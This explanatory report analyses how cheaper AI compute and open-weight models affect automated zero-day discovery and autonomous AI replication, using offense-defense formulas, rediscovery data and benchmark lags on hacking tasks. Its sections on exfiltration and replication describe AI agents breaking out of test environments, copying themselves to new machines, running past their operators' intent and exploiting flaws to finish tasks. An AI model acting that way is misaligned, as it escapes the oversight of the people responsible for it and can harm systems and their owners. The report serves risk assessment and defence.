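# How widely available AI computing power affects two risks: automated discovery of zero-day exploits and self-replicating AI

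## What effective compute, zero-day exploits and autonomous replication are

Artificial intelligence (AI) models need computing power, or "compute": specialised chips, the software that drives them and the data centres that house them. Building a model takes compute, and so does each use of it. The same amount of money buys more AI work each year, because chips improve and researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. Some developers also publish finished models for anyone to download. As a result, more people can run large amounts of AI work, and so can AI programs that act with little supervision.

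Two dangers may grow as AI computing power becomes more widely available. One is deliberate misuse, in which somebody with enough compute might automate the search for software flaws that nobody else knows about, then use them to break into other people's systems. The other is accidental harm, in which an AI system might gain access that nobody gave it, copy itself to other machines, or keep running after its operators meant it to stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treat cyberattacks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect both misuse and accidents to become more likely as more groups can train dangerous models. The two dangers need different remedies,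 because keeping criminals away from a model doesn't stop a well-meaning company's own system from getting out of its test environment.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves.

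Suppose a university has a fixed cluster of chips and efficiency triples every year. After one year, the cluster can do work that would have taken three such clusters at the start, and after two years, nine. If the university also doubles its hardware over those two years, its effective compute is eighteen times what it was. This tripling is close to the historical pace. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

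*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates investment to performance in two steps. Hardware price performance determines how many calculations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model performs with a given number of calculations. In its notation, p = f_a(f_h(i)), where p is performance, i is investment, f_h is the hardware step and f_a is the algorithmic step. In the simplest case, the gains multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many calculations and algorithms need a third as many for the same performance, each dollar buys six times as much effective compute.

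Effective compute has to be measured relative to a reference point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of measuring it relative to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, using test loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Using a different metric changes the number. Ho and colleagues instead measure from a reference year. They treat a model built in year Y with N parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, as if it had N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is the reference year and a is the rate of progress. They adjust the amount of training data in the same way. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each unit of data, so multiplying the two adjusted quantities together and then by six gives the approximate effective compute.

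The multiplication is also too simple because a better algorithm may not save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds at larger scales, developers of the largest models have gained tens of thousands of times in efficiency, while small developers have gained little more than better hardware alone would give them. It may not, as Epoch AI points out, because the experiments ran at small scales and the largest figures are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

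Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 lifts capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect unless compute also increases. They also acknowledge that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, so the pattern may partly reflect which kinds of algorithms researchers chose to look for.

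So someone who trains a model from scratch on a few rented machines may get much less of the reported efficiency gain than a large company does. If they download the company's finished model instead, they benefit from the company's scale without paying for it.

### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. For a leading model, the first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but every use requires compute again.

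The inference budget is the amount of tokens, money or machine time spent running a trained model on one task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The budget matters more than it used to because recent models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems in mathematics, science and software when they have more compute for those steps. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling and count it among the main sources of progress since early 2025.

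Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its users don't have to pay for training, so they need only inference compute and some skill to use the model's abilities. Safeguards are a weak barrier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove, and the release itself as irreversible. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in one that people can download. During that time, the developer can still monitor and limit how outsiders use the capability, provided it keeps control of the weights.

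A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To let it act, a programmer adds a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, call this scaffolding. The model and its tools together form an agent, which can take a series of actions towards a goal, such as opening files, running programs and reading the results. The harness can considerably affect what a model is able to do. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which outside groups reportedly added scaffolding to a model and found greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured. A model's test results therefore always depend on the harness and budget used.

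### How a person or a program obtains compute

Owning the hardware is the most private way to get computing power. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine needs nobody's permission, and no company sees the requests. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use capable open-weight models this way, offline and without any oversight. However, the owner must pay a large sum up front and is limited to the computing power of the chips they have.

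Renting lets people use more computing power than would be practical to own. Cloud companies lease machines for as long as a customer wants them, so someone can rent a large cluster for just a weekend. But the cloud company has a payment record and can switch the machines off, and some companies also check customers' identities.

Others pay to use a model hosted by its developer, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers can then use the strongest models on sale without having any hardware of their own. Pilz and colleagues point out that the developer can charge for each use, build in safeguards and moderate what customers do.

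The remaining route is theft. A thief may take over somebody else's machines, or use a stolen account to run a hosted model at the account owner's expense. The provider can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a permanent copy of the model, but the thief must still find hardware to run it on. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as examples of actors who might try to steal weights.

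An AI agent could in principle use any of these routes if it had money, credentials or a way to get them. Its options depend heavily on the access its operators give it. An agent that manages a company's cloud account can already start new machines, while a customer-service chatbot usually cannot.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to break the software's security. An exploit is working code or input that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, and many vulnerabilities never lead to a usable one.

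Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in 2019 in a product that many hospitals use. Nobody notices the flaw until March 2026, when somebody finds it, and by April that person has a working exploit. In May a second researcher independently finds the same flaw and reports it privately to the manufacturer. In June the manufacturer publishes a notice and a patch, which is a corrected version of the product. Some hospitals install the patch within days, others install it in the autumn, and a few never do.

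From March until the May report, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, who have had zero days to do so. People also use the word for an exploit of such a flaw. From June it is an n-day, a disclosed vulnerability, usually with a fix that many users have not installed. The n stands for the number of days since disclosure. People agree less on what to call the flaw in the weeks between the private report and the patch, when the manufacturer knows about it but the hospitals are no safer than before.

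The May case is an example of rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same vulnerability. The patch that follows blocks exploits for that vulnerability, including any the first finder had kept secret. The frequency of rediscovery largely determines how much a defender gains by searching. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, each one a defender fixes is likely to be one that some attacker already had or would soon have found, but if they rarely do, a defender can fix hundreds and barely reduce the number available to attackers.

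Disclosing a flaw tells users to update but also tells attackers where to look, so a disclosed flaw, or n-day, can do great harm to those who are slow to update. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry report that the rapid turning of flaws into exploits is affecting the time between disclosure, patch and installation. Compute can help either side search code, build exploits and write fixes faster. It probably does less to speed up installation. For example, a hospital that cannot take a scanner out of service until October gains little from receiving a patch in an hour instead of a week.

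### Exfiltration and autonomous replication

Exfiltration means moving data out of the system meant to hold it. Intruders have long done this with customer records and trade secrets. In writing on AI risk, the data are mainly a model's weights, and a human thief, an employee or the AI system itself might move them.

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computing resources without human help. Model weights stored on a disk do nothing by themselves, so the system must also find suitable hardware, install the software and start the copy running. If each copy then sets up another on a further machine, they form a replication chain. Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also covers maintaining copies and creating variants. They reported in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete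 some key steps, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud machines, although at least one laboratory experiment had produced a copy.

Exfiltration and replication often happen together, but either can happen alone. A thief who steals weights and stores them has exfiltrated without replicating. An agent built on an open-weight model can replicate without exfiltrating anything secret, because the weights are already public and the new machine can download them.

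A program could also copy an agent without copying its model. An agent consists of a model, its harness, its instructions and any stored memory, and everything except the model usually fits in a small set of files. The program could copy just those files to another computer and have the copy send its requests to a hosted model through a rented or stolen account. Such a copy needs very little hardware, but it relies on the provider, which can close the account. Security researchers have already seen the same trade-off in experimental malware (harmful software) that contacts an AI service while it runs. Bengio and colleagues explain that suspending the account disrupts such malware, and that carrying a model inside the malware would avoid the problem, but they judged models too large for that when they wrote. A copy that includes the model's weights is harder to move and needs more hardware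 to run, but no provider can shut it off unless the hardware is rented.

Replication and deliberate attack can overlap. Harm counts as misuse if a person intended it, and as an accident otherwise. Deliberately releasing a self-copying agent is misuse, whatever the agent does next. But an agent with a harmless assignment might find and use a zero-day because that was the quickest way to finish. The resulting harm would be an accident, even though attackers use the same technique.

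### Three meanings of "scales with compute"

People who say that a danger "scales with compute" may mean that more compute produces better models, allows more work on each task, or lets more copies run at once. In a search for vulnerabilities, a better model may recognise a kind of flaw that its predecessor always missed. With more work per task, an agent can spend a day instead of ten minutes testing ideas on one program. With more copies, a thousand agents can examine a thousand programs in the same afternoon.

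Better models come mostly from training, and researchers usually measure effective compute only in terms of this improvement. Running a model for longer and running more copies both use inference compute, so a budget of 1,000 machine-hours can run one agent for 1,000 hours or 1,000 agents for one hour each. Experiments are needed to show which division finds more flaws. Neither will help find a flaw that the model has no chance of recognising.

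The same distinctions apply to accidents. A better model may complete a step of replication that earlier models could not. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong and more time to recover from a failed attempt. Extra copies multiply those opportunities. In replication, the copies are themselves the concern, and each new one needs compute from somewhere.

Someone with an open-weight model and a rented cluster can pay for longer runs and more copies today, but must usually wait for a developer to release a much better model. Large developers have all three. Pilz and colleagues think these developers could help with defence even after others catch up in model quality, partly because they could run more copies of their models and run them faster.

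## Theory: how cheaper compute spreads a capability and multiplies attempts

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training lets more groups afford a model of a given quality, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets each group build a better model with the same money, which they call the performance effect. In their example, training an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, almost anyone could afford a classifier that accurate, and anyone who still had $1,000 could aim for a better one.

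Three hypothetical actors illustrate how the two effects interact. A large investor spends heavily to build the best models in the world, a smaller company spends a moderate amount, and an individual or academic group spends little. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At first, no actor's budget is enough to reach it. As efficiency improves, the large investor passes the threshold, then the company, then the individual. The large investor keeps improving in the meantime, and in Heim and Pilz's version of the example, it has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the company reaches X.

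The illustration has no dollar figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the large investor has $1 billion, the company has $10 million and the individual has $100,000, and a dollar buys three times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before. When the large investor can first afford a capability, it costs a hundred times the company's budget. The company has to wait for a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which takes log(100) / log(3), or about 4.2 years. The individual needs a ten-thousandfold gain, which takes about 8.4 years. These waits depend only on the ratio between the budgets and the pace of efficiency gains, so they are the same for an easy capability and a hard one. If efficiency rose ninefold a year instead, both waits would halve.

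Heim and Pilz call the time before poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and they want developers and governments to use it to prepare defences. The large investor may not know that the period has begun, because, as Pilz and colleagues warn, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is in wide use. They also note that large investors may not always be the first to develop a capability. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from around the same time. A similarly specialised model might give a small group a dangerous capability without a long wait.

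### Released and stolen weights

The illustration assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and that each actor can use only the models it trains.

Budgets have grown, most of all among the largest investors. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020, and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. In the invented example above, each time the large investor triples its budget, the company has to wait a year longer for the next capability the investor discovers. Efficiency gains are also unequal, because leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. New algorithms now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. The growth in the largest budgets and the unequal efficiency gains both lengthen the critical period.

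The assumption that actors use only their own models errs in the other direction, by overstating how long they must wait for a capability, and this error matters most for the two dangers here. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the hundredfold gap in training budgets no longer keeps anyone from getting Capability X, and the individual's wait of 8.4 years shrinks to the open-weight lag. Theft gives the capability only to the thief, at least at first, and possibly before the public knows that the model exists. A government would probably keep stolen weights to itself, but a thief who posted them online would in effect release the model to everyone.

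A downloaded model improves only as far as its users can improve it, through further training or a better harness, while the developer's next training run benefits from another year of efficiency gains. Releasing a model's weights therefore gives everyone the same minimum capability, but the large investor stays ahead. That lead matters less if the task has a performance ceiling, a level beyond which a better model is no more useful, because smaller actors catch up in quality as they near it. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly mattered. Searching a small program for flaws may also have a ceiling, because the program contains a limited number of them.

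A lead protects less against accidents. If a company decides that a model is uncontrollable and never deploys it, falling costs still let more groups build a similar model, and an accident could happen if just one of them deploys it.

### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt to find a usable flaw succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each attempt costs c dollars, a success costs c / p dollars on average.

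If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success, and 200 give about 98%. At $5 an attempt, a success costs $250 on average, but someone with a $250 budget will fail about 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance, they need 149 attempts, or $745.

A low price per attempt can make up for a low success rate. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts, at 50 cents an attempt, also costs $250 per success. A weak open-weight model on cheap hardware could therefore be as economical as a much better model that its developer sells at a high price. The cost per success falls in proportion to the price of compute.

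The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out of its assigned environment on any run. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no breakout. If customers then run it a million times, the expected number of breakouts is about 100. Copies that made further copies would add runs beyond those that customers started.

### When more attempts stop helping

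Attempts are rarely independent. If a model misses a flaw because its training never covered that kind of mistake, a second attempt will probably miss it too. Some targets are also beyond a given model no matter how much compute it uses.

Two sets of 100 programs can have the same average success rate of 2% per attempt. In the even set, every program has a 2% rate. In the uneven set, ten programs have a 20% rate and the other ninety have none. After 50 attempts on every program, a searcher should expect to break into about 64 programs in the even set and ten in the uneven one. After 200 attempts, the even set yields about 98 and the uneven set still yields ten. Putting only the average rate into the formula would overestimate the uneven set's result after 200 attempts nearly tenfold. When success rates vary, this method always overestimates, because repeated attempts at the easy programs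 are mostly wasted. A measured success rate that flattens as the budget grows suggests this limit.

Because of this limit, cheap compute should help indiscriminate attackers sooner than those with a single well-defended target. A spy who needs to enter one particular program, chosen at random from the uneven set, has about a 10% chance of success however much compute they buy. A thief who will take any victim can try a new program each time, so each attempt again has a 2% chance, and the thief's overall chance reaches roughly 64% after 50 attempts, as the simple formula predicts.

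False findings add a cost that cheaper compute doesn't reduce. Suppose that 2% of attempts find a real flaw, another 20% produce a convincing report of a flaw that isn't there, and an expert charges $100 to check each report. Fifty attempts cost $250 in compute and produce eleven reports on average. Checking them costs $1,100, which brings the total for one real flaw to $1,350. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $1,125. A searcher can avoid most of the checking expense when a machine can do the work, for example by running a proposed exploit on a private copy of the software. Defenders can use the same test, but they must then write a fix that doesn't break anything else.

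### Attack and defence when both sides search more

Defenders can buy cheap search too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their effort together. They describe a program with N flaws, an attacker who spends effort A and a defender who spends effort D. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

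E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The left-hand part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The fraction is the share of all flaws the defender has missed, and so the chance that a given flaw the attacker finds is still a zero-day.

With 100 flaws and ten units of effort on each side, the attacker finds ten and the defender has found about one of those, which leaves nine zero-days. At 50 units each, the attacker has 25 zero-days. At 90 units each, the number is back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. If the attacker spends half as much as the defender, the number of zero-days halves but still peaks when the defender has found half the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. As their effort grows, the defender finds so many flaws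 that few are left for the attacker to find alone.

An attacker may need only one zero-day, so the defender gains the most from finding the last few flaws. In the same model, the attacker must spend N / (N − D) units of effort to expect one zero-day. That is two units when the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, ten at 90 flaws, and a hundred at 99. A defender who stops at 90 flaws has raised the attacker's costs tenfold, but a tenfold fall in the price of compute would cancel that increase.

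War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, carried the optimistic version of this argument, in which defenders eventually find every discoverable flaw and leave attackers nothing. This outcome depends on the supply of flaws running out. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their formula that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, but programmers introduce them all the time. If they add 100 flaws a year to a product and each survives for seven years, about 700 exist at any moment. If defenders find each one within about five weeks, about ten exist. Faster search can therefore greatly reduce the number of flaws without eliminating them, provided that companies don't use the same cheap compute to write far more code with the same density of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves expect a decisive advantage for defenders only if tools find large majorities of the flaws and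 find them faster than new ones are added.

In their missile example, defenders can never cover everything. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its missile and both sides fire equal numbers, on average five of ten missiles get through, or 50 of a hundred, so more investment on both sides only adds to the damage. Whether cheaper search favours defenders depends on whether a large, constantly changing program is more like the fixed list of 100 flaws or the missiles. The fixed list seems a reasonable description of small, stable programs, but it's much less clear that it fits an operating system with decades of accumulated code.

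Eric Rescorla made the pessimistic case in 2005. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier work on how quickly returns diminish when testing large systems, once the most obvious bugs are gone. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Rescorla also argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defensive search hardly reduces the attackers' supply of flaws, and more search by everyone strongly favours attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula gives nearly the same result when effort is low, but they disagree with him about what happens later.

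### How often two searchers find the same flaw

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the chance that the defender also knows of a flaw the attacker has found is D / N. Rediscovery rates therefore give a rough estimate of the share of flaws that defenders have found.

Published rediscovery rates vary widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them still unknown to the public. The average exploit survived 6.9 years after its discovery. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in widely used software and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. Earlier estimates had ranged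 from 1% to 9%.

The two studies looked at different searchers. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to software makers by people who often examine the same products at the same time. Over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection and could count a rediscovery only when it became public. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out, critics of government stockpiles worry more about a rival agency finding the same flaw and keeping it secret. The risk also depends on the period measured, and Lawfare puts the risk of rediscovery in Ablon and Bogart's collection at less than 1% over the first ninety days. Not all practitioners recognised the long lifetimes. Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a zero-day to a law enforcement customer, told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits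 Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year.

If searchers picked flaws at random, rediscovery rates between 5% and 22% would mean that defenders had found well under half of them, and that more search on both sides would still help attackers. But searchers don't pick at random, so a high rediscovery rate can mean either that defenders have found most of the flaws or that everyone has been looking in the same place. For example, the Heartbleed flaw, in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

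Both help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do, so they judge the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. If both sides run the same popular model, their findings may well overlap, but an attacker with an unusual model or method could still find other flaws. The human data can't show how large the overlap will be, though rediscoveries observed in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, offer one early check.

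### Patches and the people who don't install them

The attacker's count of zero-days leaves out n-days. Ablon and Bogart observe that attackers need zero-days mainly against organisations that keep their software up to date, and can use n-days against the rest.

If an attacker can turn every published patch into an exploit, anyone who never updates is exposed to every flaw that either side has found. The table extends the example of a program with 100 flaws, with equal effort on both sides.

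| Effort on each side | Flaws usable against someone who patches at once | Flaws usable against someone who never patches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Raising defensive search from 50 to 90 units of effort makes a user who installs fixes promptly much safer and one who neglects them less safe. Real attackers can't exploit every patch, and most users fall between these extremes, but a large increase in defensive search could still widen the gap between well-run organisations and everyone else. Its overall effect would depend on how quickly people install fixes.

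It also matters which side gets good tools first. Heim and Pilz hope that large developers will use their best models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If the defender's model finds everything the attacker's weaker model could find, and users install the fixes in time, the attacker gains nothing from a larger budget. The defender's head start must therefore be long enough to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Pilz and colleagues add that automated defences may need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates new risks. An agent with such access could cause a serious accident.

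## Data on how fast AI capability becomes cheap and downloadable

### Algorithmic efficiency

In the earlier hypothetical example, the company with a hundredth of the large investor's budget had to wait 4.2 years for a capability if efficiency tripled every year. Estimates of the real pace vary so widely that the wait could be little more than one year.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, a gain of roughly three times a year. Their 95% confidence interval is five to fourteen months, or about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. A more recent central estimate is about six times a year, with a range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. The highest figures, from 16 to 60 times a year, are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers cut the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already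 reached.

Small differences in the yearly rate soon become large ones. The table assumes constant chip prices.

| Gain per year | Gain over two years | Cost two years later of matching a $100 million training run | Wait for a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | $390,000 | 1.7 years |
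| 60 times | 3,600 times | $28,000 | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out the later stages of training that teach a model to reason and use tools. Catch-up estimates use benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test problems) and follow the cheapest model to reach each score. Developers who are catching up also have help that the leader lacked. They know the goal is achievable, can read methods that have leaked or been published, and can train on the stronger model's answers. This help doesn't speed up the leader, so the 16 to 60 range is a poor guide to how quickly the best models improve.

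Catch-up rates are also easy to overestimate. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, both score about 142. Epoch AI puts their training compute at 3.3 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^24 calculations respectively, so DeepSeek used about an eighth as much. An eightfold efficiency gain every three months would compound to several thousandfold in a year, which is hardly credible. DeepSeek was probably already using compute more efficiently than Anthropic in February, in which case the gap reflects a difference between the two companies rather than progress over time. Estimates that use many models reduce this problem, but they still select the most compute-efficient developer at each capability level.

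The threefold figure is based on the longest record. The rate at which a poorer group could train its own version of a known capability is probably higher, but nobody has established by how much.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Most people use models that somebody else trained, so the price of running a model affects them more directly than the price of training one. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. MIT's FutureTech research group put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the group attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, close to Ho and colleagues' figure.

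The rate of decline is lower when measured from a single developer's prices. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023, and about a fifteenth of that for GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many benchmarks. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so the price fell a little under fourfold a year. Such estimates depend heavily on the starting point. Prices tend to drop fastest just after a capability appears, when a second seller enters the market, so a trend fitted to those months will look steeper than one fitted to several years.

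All these figures measure the falling price of a fixed level of capability. The price of the best model on sale has barely changed. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, lists every version of Anthropic's Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Someone whose task always needs the newest model therefore pays the same price for a better model each time.

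Each attempt at a task costs the price per token multiplied by the tokens used, and failed attempts raise the cost of each success. Newer models often use more tokens because they reason for longer. Willison cites measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for its predecessor. If the price per token had fallen by a third between the two versions, the output for each task would still have cost about 10% more. Success rates matter even more on hard tasks, because a model that never gets past the fourth step of an attack can't complete it however cheap its tokens are.

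*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $6.12. The gap was far wider between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at $0.28. An attacker's money may therefore go about 45 times as far on tasks that an open-weight model can do reliably. The comparison doesn't show how costs differ on harder tasks, where the cheaper model fails more often.

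List prices can also overstate the difference in cost between models. GLM-5.2's output tokens cost less than a fifth as much as those of Opus, yet a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. Even at the input prices Willison lists, those tokens would have cost $140 and $500. Providers must have discounted most of them, presumably because an agent resends the growing record of its work to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text they have already processed.

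### The open-weight lag on general benchmarks

Anyone who wants to use a model without a company watching must wait for open weights. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

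That is a lenient test. When the researchers required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, shows why the lag is hard to measure. Its score of 151.6 lies between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, at 153.5. But its margin of error runs from 148 to 159, which includes the central score of GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days after it.

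Epoch AI earlier found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025. The change from three months to four is smaller than the difference between the lenient and strict tests, so it's weak evidence that closed developers' lead is growing. Both figures may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

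Others have tried to measure the lag for a single model, GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and finds GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* identifies it as the first open-weight model that felt as useful as Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming agent, 204 days (about 6.8 months) after Opus 4.5. The second measure rests on one experienced user's judgement, but it may be closer to what an attacker needs, because an agent has to keep working through a long task.

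### The lag on hacking tasks

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro five attempts each at 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program or exploiting a website, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

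AISI reports a lag of 4 to 7 months based on these results, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range is too favourable to V4-Pro, whose lag on long attacks must exceed seven months. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so a determined user might do somewhat better.

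Newer results don't settle whether the lag is still shrinking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated the lag at 5.7 months across 291 tasks, according to The Decoder.

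| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks (Epoch AI) | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the strict test |
| General benchmarks (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Usefulness as a programming agent (Interconnects) | GLM-5.2 | 6.8 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
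| Long simulated attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Cyber benchmarks, mostly exploit construction (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

An open-weight model can be only months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

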